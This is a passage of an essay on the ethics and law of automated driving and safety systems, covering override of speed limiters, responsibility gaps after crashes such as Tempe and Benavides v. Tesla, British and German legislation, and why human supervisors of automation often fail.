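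A drunk driver has no good objection under the harm principle. Even Ratoff agrees that the state may forbid drunk driving, and a device that prevents it takes away nothing the driver was entitled to do. A sober driver whom the car misjudges has a much better complaint. Even a very low error rate, such as one sober trip in a thousand wrongly stopped, would strand someone who makes three trips a day about once a year, perhaps late at night somewhere she feels unsafe. Whether the law respects her autonomy depends largely on that error rate and on what the car lets her do next. The word "limit" in the section may help, since it seems to allow a car to drive slowly to a safe place instead of refusing to move.

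### Driving a patient to hospital

Critics of fixed limiters often imagine a driver rushing someone to hospital. Santoni de Sio and Fossa, for example, think that a speed control nobody can override, even in an emergency, may be a problem for human autonomy. Suppose a man is bleeding heavily, the ambulance is far away and his wife decides to drive him ten kilometres along a road with a limit of 50 km/h. Driving at 70 km/h would save about three and a half minutes.

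An override lets her act on the fact that these minutes matter more than usual, which the limiter cannot detect. It also leaves the decision with the person who will have to live with the result. If the limiter holds her at 50 and her husband dies in the car, she will probably believe, perhaps correctly, that the limiter caused his death.

The override puts other people on the road at extra risk. Under the fourth-power rule, driving at 70 instead of 50 makes a fatal crash almost four times as likely. At the average American death rate of one per 93 million miles, this adds a chance of about 1 in 5 million that somebody will die during the ten kilometres. If the added risk is a hundred times higher because she is frightened and driving through streets with pedestrians, it is about 1 in 50,000. Even then, if arriving earlier improves her husband's chance of survival by just one percentage point,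 the benefit is about 500 times the added risk, so the override is clearly worth having in a real emergency like this one.

Most uses of an override will not be like this one. On the same assumptions, the override prevents more deaths than it causes if at least one use in 500 is a real emergency. Drivers in the British trials seem to have overridden their limiters on ordinary journeys, so it is uncertain whether real use would meet even that standard. The calculation also leaves out injuries, which are much more numerous than deaths.

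An override that records each use, so that the driver may have to justify it later, might keep most of the limiter's benefit while restricting drivers less. Rule 16 of the Ethics Commission already recommends something similar for partly automated cars, whose records should show whether the driver or the system was in control. The wife could justify her override with the hospital's admission record. Someone who overrides the limiter every morning on the way to work would soon be unable to justify it.

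If the car logs overrides, a driver who distrusts the police may hesitate at the worst moment, even though a court would probably have accepted her reasons. A detailed record also shows where she has been, and insurers would like to have it. The Ethics Commission warns that even voluntary schemes, such as insurance that depends on how a customer drives, can pressure people to conform. These problems are manageable if the car records only the overrides, keeps the record on board and releases it only after a crash or a speeding offence. With those limits, a logged override seems a fair compromise for speed limiters, because the driver keeps her discretion and the people she endangers can demand a reason.

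The compromise works less well for a car that detects drunkenness. The wife's override relies on her judgement, and alcohol impairs judgement. A drunk driver may believe that he is sober, or that his errand is urgent, and a record of his mistake will not help the person he hits. For him, a button that calls an ambulance or a taxi would be better than one that starts the engine.

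## Who is responsible when an automated safety system fails

Calling something "responsible" for a harm can simply mean that it caused the harm. If a fixed speed limiter slows a bleeding man's journey to hospital and he dies, the limiter may be partly responsible in this sense, but nobody can sensibly blame it. Calling a person responsible can also mean that she deserves blame, owes others an explanation, had a duty to prevent the harm or has to pay for it. When a human driver runs someone over, most of these usually apply to the driver. When the task is automated, they may apply to different people who have never met, and some may apply to nobody.

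### A collision in Tempe

*Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) describes the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. In March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle loaded with shopping bags across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, at night, when an Uber test car hit her at 40 mph. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to make the car's behaviour less erratic. The system was not designed to alert the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had probably been watching a television show.

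Many things caused this death, including the software's failure to classify Herzberg correctly, the disabled automatic emergency braking, Vasquez's inattention and Herzberg's decision to cross there, but not all of them were faults. Uber, Vasquez and the state of Arizona all had duties to prevent such a collision, and federal investigators later criticised all three. Uber also owed the public an explanation. It settled with Herzberg's family within a fortnight, before any court had considered who was to blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

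### Control, knowledge and machines that learn

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if she had control over what happened, meaning she could have acted differently, and knew the relevant facts. But ignorance is a poor excuse if she should have known. Vasquez failed to see Herzberg in time only because she was not watching the road.

Both conditions are harder to meet in a variation on the Tempe collision. Suppose a driverless taxi with working brakes hits a woman pushing a loaded bicycle. The taxi's software had been trained on millions of examples to recognise people, but it classified her as a parked bicycle. The passenger in the back had no controls and did not know how the software had classified her. The engineers chose the training method, but they never wrote a rule to ignore her, and their tests did not reveal the problem. The firm could have kept the taxi off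 the road, but it had tested the taxi carefully and had no particular reason to expect this mistake.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that such cases are an inevitable result of machines that learn. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it and could predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer's instructions tell the operator how it will behave, and so give her control of it. She answers for the results if it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
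3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn. No instructions can specify in advance what it will do.
4. Human supervision cannot always restore control, because the machine may have more information than the supervisor or act too fast for her.
5. Some of the machine's actions are therefore ones for which it would be unjust to hold either the operator or the manufacturer responsible.
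6. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis.

The result is a responsibility gap, a harm that someone seemingly ought to answer for although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

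Today's driverless cars fit the third step less well than Matthias's examples, such as a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. Companies generally train their driving software, test it and release it as a fixed version. Engineers cannot determine everything a neural network has learned, but they can test the version that will be on the road.

Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge too quickly. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors, and so does not help to assign responsibility. But people can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. On its record so far, Waymo can expect roughly one crash with serious injury or death for every 90 million miles. It cannot predict where the crash will happen, but it can be held responsible for taking that risk. If the risk was reasonable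 and the firm was careful, there may still be nobody to blame for the particular collision, which is a much smaller gap in responsibility than Matthias describes.

The argument is even weaker when applied to a fixed limiter. If its map is out of date, someone can look up the entry and find out who failed to update it.

### Four gaps in one collision

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps, the gap in blame. All four could arise from the taxi's collision with the woman and her bicycle.

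Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "culpability gap" for cases where harm occurs but no one can fairly be blamed. When an automated car crashes, the car maker, the firm that wrote the software, the supplier of the training data and the agency that approved the car may all have contributed, and each may have a legitimate excuse. Large bureaucracies have long caused harm that no single official could have foreseen or stopped, so the problem is not unique to machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that if people can regularly avoid blame, they will have less reason to be careful, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

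The woman's husband may care more about understanding why the taxi did not stop than about punishing anyone. If the engineer he asks can say only that the network gave "parked bicycle" a higher score than "pedestrian", there is a moral accountability gap, because the people involved cannot explain their own part in what happened. A company can also create this gap by telling its engineers to keep quiet to protect trade secrets.

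Officials owe citizens public accountability. Residents may ask why the city or the regulator let the taxi use that road. If officials relied on private test data that they could not interpret or were not free to publish, they cannot give a proper answer. This can happen even if the crash was nobody's fault.

The active responsibility gap exists before the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include in it people who do not recognise their duty and people who lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, an engineer might notice that the training data contains few people pushing loaded bicycles, but think that this is another team's problem. Or she might know that it is hers but be unable to get a release delayed.

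The active gap seems the most important of the four, because closing it could have saved the woman's life. Blame and explanations come too late to help her, though the prospect of facing them may make engineers more careful.

### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as follows. If people can trace responsibility for a harm caused by a machine to a human being, that person can answer for it and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a proper target for blame either, then the demand to hold someone responsible has no basis, so there is still no gap.

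This is convincing for a death by lightning. The taxi is different because people built it, approved it and sent it down that street. Even if none of them deserves blame, the husband can reasonably demand that they explain what they decided and why. Tigard's argument therefore works better against a gap in blame than against the gaps in accountability. Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines. That would not help the husband much, because although a company can correct or scrap a taxi, the taxi cannot apologise to him or understand what it did.

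According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, the philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these need be a problem. Champagne replies that this makes no more sense than speaking of calamities that bother nobody. The reply depends too much on the word "gap". If Königs spoke instead of harms without a culprit, one could still ask what is bad about them. The answer depends on what blame would have achieved, such as deterring carelessness or compensating the victim, and on whether something else could achieve it.

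Gogoshin (2024) is more sceptical about blame itself, and argues in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that the practice of holding people responsible is flawed, so gaps in it threaten little of value. People do often blame others too quickly and too harshly. But a flawed practice may still protect something of value, and the husband can want an answer without wanting anyone to suffer for what happened.

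Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, give a more practical reason to doubt the responsibility gap. They argue that harm caused by a machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think the real problem is whether people have built the machine so that its risks are morally acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such machines to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this if the risk was as low as technology allowed and each person's risk was kept small.

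Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers know what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but it is much less clear how many examples of people with loaded bicycles a careful company should collect. The objection is good while the standards of care are unsettled. It also suggests that the culpability gap can shrink, because once engineers agree on what a careful company should do, a company can be blamed for doing less.

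### Spreading the cost among users

Even if nobody deserves blame, someone has to pay for the injury. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) consider making the manufacturer pay, but worry that this would discourage companies from developing cars that could save lives. They also consider giving users a duty to watch the road and intervene, but think this would be legitimate only if users had a real chance of preventing the crash. Otherwise, it would mean blaming people for deaths they could not have stopped.

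They prefer that all users share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance. People who use the same kind of car on similar roads put other people's lives at much the same risk. If one woman's taxi hits somebody and her neighbour's does not, the difference is luck, so it would be unfair to make her pay for the whole harm. If a million users together cause ten fatal crashes a year, and each crash costs €3 million in compensation, each user would pay €30 a year.

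This seems a fair way to compensate victims, but it could weaken the manufacturer's motive to prevent crashes. A company could save money by skimping on testing while its customers pay for any resulting crashes. The scheme would work better if insurers could recover their costs from a careless manufacturer. An insurer can also pay the husband without finding out why the taxi failed, which leaves him without an explanation.

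### Gaps that people might welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and a person has to sacrifice one whatever she does. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may decide as well as anyone could and still feel that she has wronged the patient she did not save. People can pretend that such choices are not tragic, hand them to someone else, or take responsibility and live with the result. Handing a choice to another person often only moves the distress to that person. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher thinks delegating to one could spare people some of this burden, provided they also accept that nobody needs to take responsibility for the choice.

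Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices, and to machines that are reliable and take account of the conflicting duties. These limits exclude most failures of automated cars. The Tempe crash involved no tragic choice, because braking earlier would not have sacrificed anything that mattered morally. The wife driving her bleeding husband to hospital may face one, between his life and the safety of people on the road. But a fixed limiter takes no account of these conflicting duties, so his argument does not cover it.

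Danaher discusses Ezio Di Nucci's objection that people who delegate a decision keep their responsibility for the outcome. On this view, hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are still responsible if it goes wrong, because they chose to use the machine. Danaher answers with two farmers who let an arbitrator divide a field. They can be right to delegate the decision without being responsible for exactly where the arbitrator draws the line. This shows that delegation can reduce responsibility, but the comparison is weaker for machines, because the farmers can ask an arbitrator for reasons. People who delegate to a machine would have to ask its designers, who might then face the burden that the machine was supposed to remove.

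### How British and German law assign responsibility

Legislators can act before philosophers agree about responsibility gaps. *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (Santoni de Sio, 2016), a paper for the Dutch road authority, recommended that governments introduce automated cars together with new rules on criminal responsibility and compensation. Britain and Germany have since done so, in different ways.

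Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person in position to control a car while it drives itself. She has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, so if it does 70 mph in a temporary 50 mph limit, she has not committed a speeding offence. She can lose the immunity if the car signals her to take over and she fails to do so in the time allowed. She also keeps a driver's other duties, such as ensuring that children wear seat belts. The immunity covers only cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, and a speed limiter does not make a car self-driving.

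Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The government can fine these companies, and withholding or falsifying important safety information is a crime. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the insurer must compensate anyone an automated car injures while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

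The main parts of the 2024 Act were not yet in force in late 2026, so the user-in-charge immunity had been enacted but did not yet protect drivers. The government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027, with permits for small pilot services of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving has been in force since July 2021, and a 2022 ordinance added detailed technical rules. The Act requires a driverless car to have a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it is stuck. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly, and whether they really keep control is a separate problem. The manufacturer has to assess the car's risks and protect it against hacking, and the registered keeper has to maintain it. The keeper is liable for injuries up to €10 million, twice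 the usual limit, even when not at fault, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

The German system is in use. Companies need federal approval for the vehicle and local approval for the area where it will operate. An early approval, in 2022, was for a driverless parking system in a garage at Stuttgart airport.

| Question | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the injured person? | The car's insurer, which may recover the money from someone at fault | The keeper, through insurance |
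| Who must prevent crashes? | The authorised entity, and a licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge | The manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor, each with different duties |
| Whom can the state punish? | Companies that break their duties or hide safety information, and individuals for their own offences, but not the user-in-charge for how the car drives | Individuals whose own negligence caused the injury; companies can face fines |
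| Does anyone deserve blame? | Depends on what people did and knew | Depends on what people did and knew |

A parliament can settle the first three questions by passing a law, but a law cannot make someone blameworthy. If the keeper of a car in Germany pays for a crash she could not have prevented, she has met a legal obligation but is not to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new legal rules are enough to close responsibility gaps.

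The law can nevertheless affect who deserves blame for later crashes. Until a statute assigns the task of monitoring cars after their release, ten companies may each reasonably believe that another is doing it. Once one company has that duty and the means to carry it out, it no longer has this excuse. If it ignores reports that its taxis keep mistaking people for parked bicycles, its managers deserve blame for the next collision. Clear duties can therefore close much of the active responsibility gap and part of the culpability gap, but a gap remains when everyone did what they should and the taxi still failed.

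### Wrongly blamed or no longer asked

The British immunity protects the user-in-charge from wrongful blame, which can offend her dignity. Suppose a court convicted her of careless driving because her car killed a cyclist in half a second, too fast for any human to react. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin regard this as a kind of defamation, because the court would be falsely declaring that she killed someone through inattention. On Waldron's account of dignity as rank, the conviction would also lower her public standing for something she did not do. But the court would still treat her as a person whose choices matter, and she could answer that she had no chance to stop the car.

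People can also object to no longer being held responsible. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished resenting or arguing with a person from seeing her as something to manage, cure or train. The second attitude can be right towards a small child, but it is insulting to an adult who knows what she is doing. Suppose a judge cancels an 80-year-old woman's speeding fine on the grounds that old people can't be expected to understand road signs. She saves money, but she might well prefer to pay the fine than be excused for that reason.

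Being answerable for one's actions can be valuable, even though people usually try to avoid blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see explaining oneself to others as part of reflecting on one's own actions and having meaningful relationships. When a friend asks a driver why she was going so fast, the friend assumes that she had a reason and could have chosen differently.

The user-in-charge's immunity does not insult her in that way, because it is based on the fact that she was not driving and does not imply that she can't drive well. She also remains answerable for her own decisions, such as ignoring the car's request to take over. The driver of a car with a fixed speed limiter can no longer be blamed for exceeding its maximum speed or given credit for staying below it. This is a real but small change in what she can answer for, because people rarely praise each other for staying below a maximum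 speed and she remains answerable for the rest of her driving.

Relieving someone of responsibility for a death can also stop them from expressing regret. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander does not, and other people would think less of him if he felt nothing. A passenger whose driverless taxi kills a child may feel something similar, because the taxi was there to take her home. If the company's lawyers tell her that the death has nothing to do with her and that she must not contact the parents, they protect her from undeserved blame but also prevent her from telling the parents she is sorry. The law could protect her from punishment and still allow her to speak to them.

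False blame is usually the worse of the two wrongs for the person who suffers it, because she can lose her freedom and her reputation. But engineers and managers have a weaker claim to relief from blame than passengers do, because they made decisions about the car. If they blame the algorithm, they are asking to be treated as bystanders to their own work, and the victim's family loses the chance to question them. The British Act provides for inspectors who investigate crashes to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. This may encourage engineers to speak openly. The husband of the woman with the bicycle could then learn why the taxi did not stop, although he might hear it only from an inspector, not from the people who put the taxi on the road.

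## Whether a human supervisor solves the problem

If nobody on board can answer for a driverless taxi, an obvious remedy is to add a supervisor who watches the machine and takes over when it goes wrong. This seems to protect both dignity and responsibility, because a person would still have the final say over anything that could kill, and after a crash the victim's family could ask the supervisor why she had not prevented it.

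Adding a human supervisor solves the problem only if the supervisor is able to prevent accidents. Watching a machine is itself a safety task, and people tend to do it badly. The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, for example, had a supervisor in the driver's seat.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted people to stay in charge of decisions to kill. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that merely requiring an operator somewhere in the "kill chain" is too loose, because the operator may have little information and very little time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, make the same point about someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes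 on. They propose two conditions a system must meet to be under meaningful human control, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that if either were different, its behaviour would change to match. Good results so far do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very reliably. Researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

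The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects. The same person must understand all of this. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap.

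Neither condition requires a supervisor. The relevant reasons may be a legislator's, and the person who understands the system may be an engineer. A fixed speed limiter with an accurate map tracks the legislature's reasons for the limit, and someone at the manufacturer may understand it well enough to satisfy tracing, even though the driver cannot override it. But it does not respond to the reasons of a woman driving her bleeding husband to hospital. Whether it is under meaningful human control therefore depends on whether her reasons are among the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the conditions can still disagree about which reasons are relevant. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the relevant reasons sometimes do not favour any one option, so there is no single correct response for the system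 to track.

Meeting the conditions for meaningful human control does not make a system good, either. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot spare civilians has meaningful control over it and is guilty of what it does.

The conditions are still a useful guide to what a supervisor would need. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to find out whether drivers are able and motivated, in practice, to do what the system expects of them. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) add in *Meaningful human control* that a person's responsibility should be proportional to her ability and authority to control the system.

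### Why supervisors fail

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why that ability is hard to preserve. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers had automated normal operation and left a human operator to handle whatever went wrong. Designers often regarded operators as unreliable, but left them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

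One of these tasks was to watch for rare faults. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators alert by having them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The operator's other task was to take over. Manual skill deteriorates without practice, so an experienced operator may lose it after years of monitoring. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. A supervisor who has to act at once has no time to do this, and she needs more skill than normal because something unusual has happened.

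Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If the computer takes more into account and works faster, the supervisor cannot follow it in real time. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and has no good basis for doing so if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place.

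Later experiments support much of this. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track until it failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they had come to expect the car to avoid it.

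Human supervisors also need time to take over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. When the car asked them to resume control in non-emergency conditions, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. People respond faster when the situation is urgent. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Even that is about twice the 1.3 seconds' warning that an alarm could have given the safety driver in Tempe.

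Besides lack of time, automation bias can cause human supervisors to fail. This is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends even when there is good evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

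Training does not seem to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small and used written cases, but the comparison is fair because both groups diagnosed the same cases.

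Some famous examples of automation bias are weaker evidence than these experiments. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) begins with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Jones attributes this to a crew unwilling to challenge their computer's identification of the aircraft. But the US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, so on that account the crew would have done better to trust the system more.

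### Measuring the supervisor's contribution

A supervisor might have full authority to override a machine and still make almost no difference to what it does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. They are concerned with causal responsibility, which is the human's actual contribution to the outcome, and define it as

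*Resp*(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the action finally taken, and *Y* is everything the automation sensed, worked out and selected. *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The denominator is how uncertain someone would be about the action knowing nothing about the case. The numerator is how uncertain she would still be after learning everything the automation had done. In the model, only the human can cause that remaining uncertainty, so the fraction is the human's share.

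Suppose a remote supervisor looks after driverless taxis that have stopped because their software is unsure. The software recommends "go" in half of the cases and "wait" in the other half. The supervisor follows the recommendation except in 10% of cases, which she picks at random. The final actions are still evenly split, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her action with 90% confidence, which leaves

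−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is therefore about 0.47, although she changes only one decision in ten. Other habits give other scores:

| What the supervisor does | Share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 |
| Departs from it at random in 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| Departs from it at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| Departs from it in exactly the 10% of cases where it is wrong | 0.47 |
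| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

(The fourth row assumes that the software's errors are spread evenly over both recommendations and that nobody could predict them from its own data.)

The measure does not track merit or blame. A supervisor who catches every error scores the same as one who rolls a ten-sided die to decide when to depart from a recommendation, because random departures also count as a contribution. Even someone who reverses every recommendation scores zero, because her actions are perfectly predictable. The score is also an average over many cases, so it cannot show who caused a particular crash.

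Douer and Meyer claim to measure only causal responsibility, but they also assume that a human needs some of it to have meaningful control. That assumption is doubtful. A supervisor who carefully checks a machine that happens to be right every time scores zero on their measure, but she could still be a good safeguard. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* holds instead that control depends mainly on whether the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons and goals.

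The measure is more useful for showing how little an override can contribute. Douer and Meyer apply it to an imaginary weapon that picks out targets but always leaves the final decision to the operator. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from harmless objects, her share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. Leaving out time pressure, the results are the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it. The calculations assume a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. Tired people with a poor idea of its abilities might contribute more, but only by overruling it at the wrong times.

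### Tempe and Key Largo

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A case fits the idea only if the supervisor had little control over the failure and took blame that belonged elsewhere.

The Tempe crash fits in some respects. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. They accused her of negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Yet the National Transportation Safety Board found many problems at Uber. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, and its managers rarely reviewed the available video of safety drivers.

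The investigators nevertheless gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. She had looked at her phone throughout the trip, and they concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. Vasquez therefore had more control than the people Elish has in mind. But Uber had given her a task at which Bainbridge would have expected most people to fail eventually, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her inattention. Vasquez deserved some blame, but it is hard to see why she should have been the only person prosecuted. Kozlovski makes the related point that nobody can achieve tracing by arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person. The driver also needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible for her to intervene.

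A civil jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed but required him to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

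Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a similar car as an example of poor control. Its maker advertises how much it can do by itself, the driver must supervise it constantly, and the car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. At the trial, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on unsuitable roads. McGee testified that he had trusted it too much and expected it to brake. Tesla blamed him alone, and pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

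In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he was pressing the accelerator of a car he was not watching, and a jury could reasonably give him most of the fault. The verdict is better evidence against the view that a supervisor's negligence clears the manufacturer. If a company can foresee that its customers will stop paying attention, their inattention is one of the risks of its product. A civil jury can recognize this by dividing fault among several parties, but a criminal trial is badly suited to it because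 the court must decide whether a particular defendant is guilty.

### When people should obey the machine

Giving a human the final decision can be the wrong rule in an emergency, although supporters of human supervision usually favour it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, while the matching system in the cargo plane instructed its pilots to descend. The cargo pilots followed their system, but the Russian crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

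The automatic systems had better information than the controller because they were coordinating with each other and he did not know which instructions they had given the pilots. He was also working two stations alone while a colleague rested, with his main telephone line out of service and his warning system partly switched off for maintenance. German investigators criticised the company that employed him for tolerating this. They also criticised international rules that left pilots unsure which instruction took priority. Aviation authorities have since clarified that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it.

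In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision blamed the controller and stabbed him to death. A Swiss court, however, convicted four of the company's managers of negligent homicide in 2007. Courts can therefore avoid creating a moral crumple zone if they look at who arranged the supervisor's work.

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX planes were right to resist the automation. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if it appeared to be too high. In October 2018 a faulty reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in similar circumstances the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

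Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard. It assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but had not tested this against the several alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at once. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a pilot should check in advance whether a system will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. The Lion Air pilots could hardly check MCAS, because nobody had told them about it. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive still remarked that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the procedures, which is close to a pure case of what Elish describes.

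These disasters happened in aviation, which trains its supervisors far more thoroughly than any car company does. The crew at Überlingen would have survived if they had deferred to the machine, but over Indonesia and Ethiopia the machine was the danger. Whether the human or the machine should have final authority depends on which has better information, and the human operator may not be able to tell. A sensible rule specifies this in advance for each kind of system and gives the human a simple way to switch off a device that depends on one sensor or one map.

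### Laws that require a supervisor

Legislators have often required human oversight without finding out whether it works. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect. His more original claim was that the policies do harm by making bad systems look legitimate. An agency that would have trouble defending a faulty algorithm can say that an official makes the final decision, and critics then argue about the official instead of asking whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that officials fail partly because they often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

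Jones found a similar pattern in five case studies from American and European law. Lawmakers responded to problems with automation by simply adding or removing a human, and the value they wanted to protect often ended up less secure.
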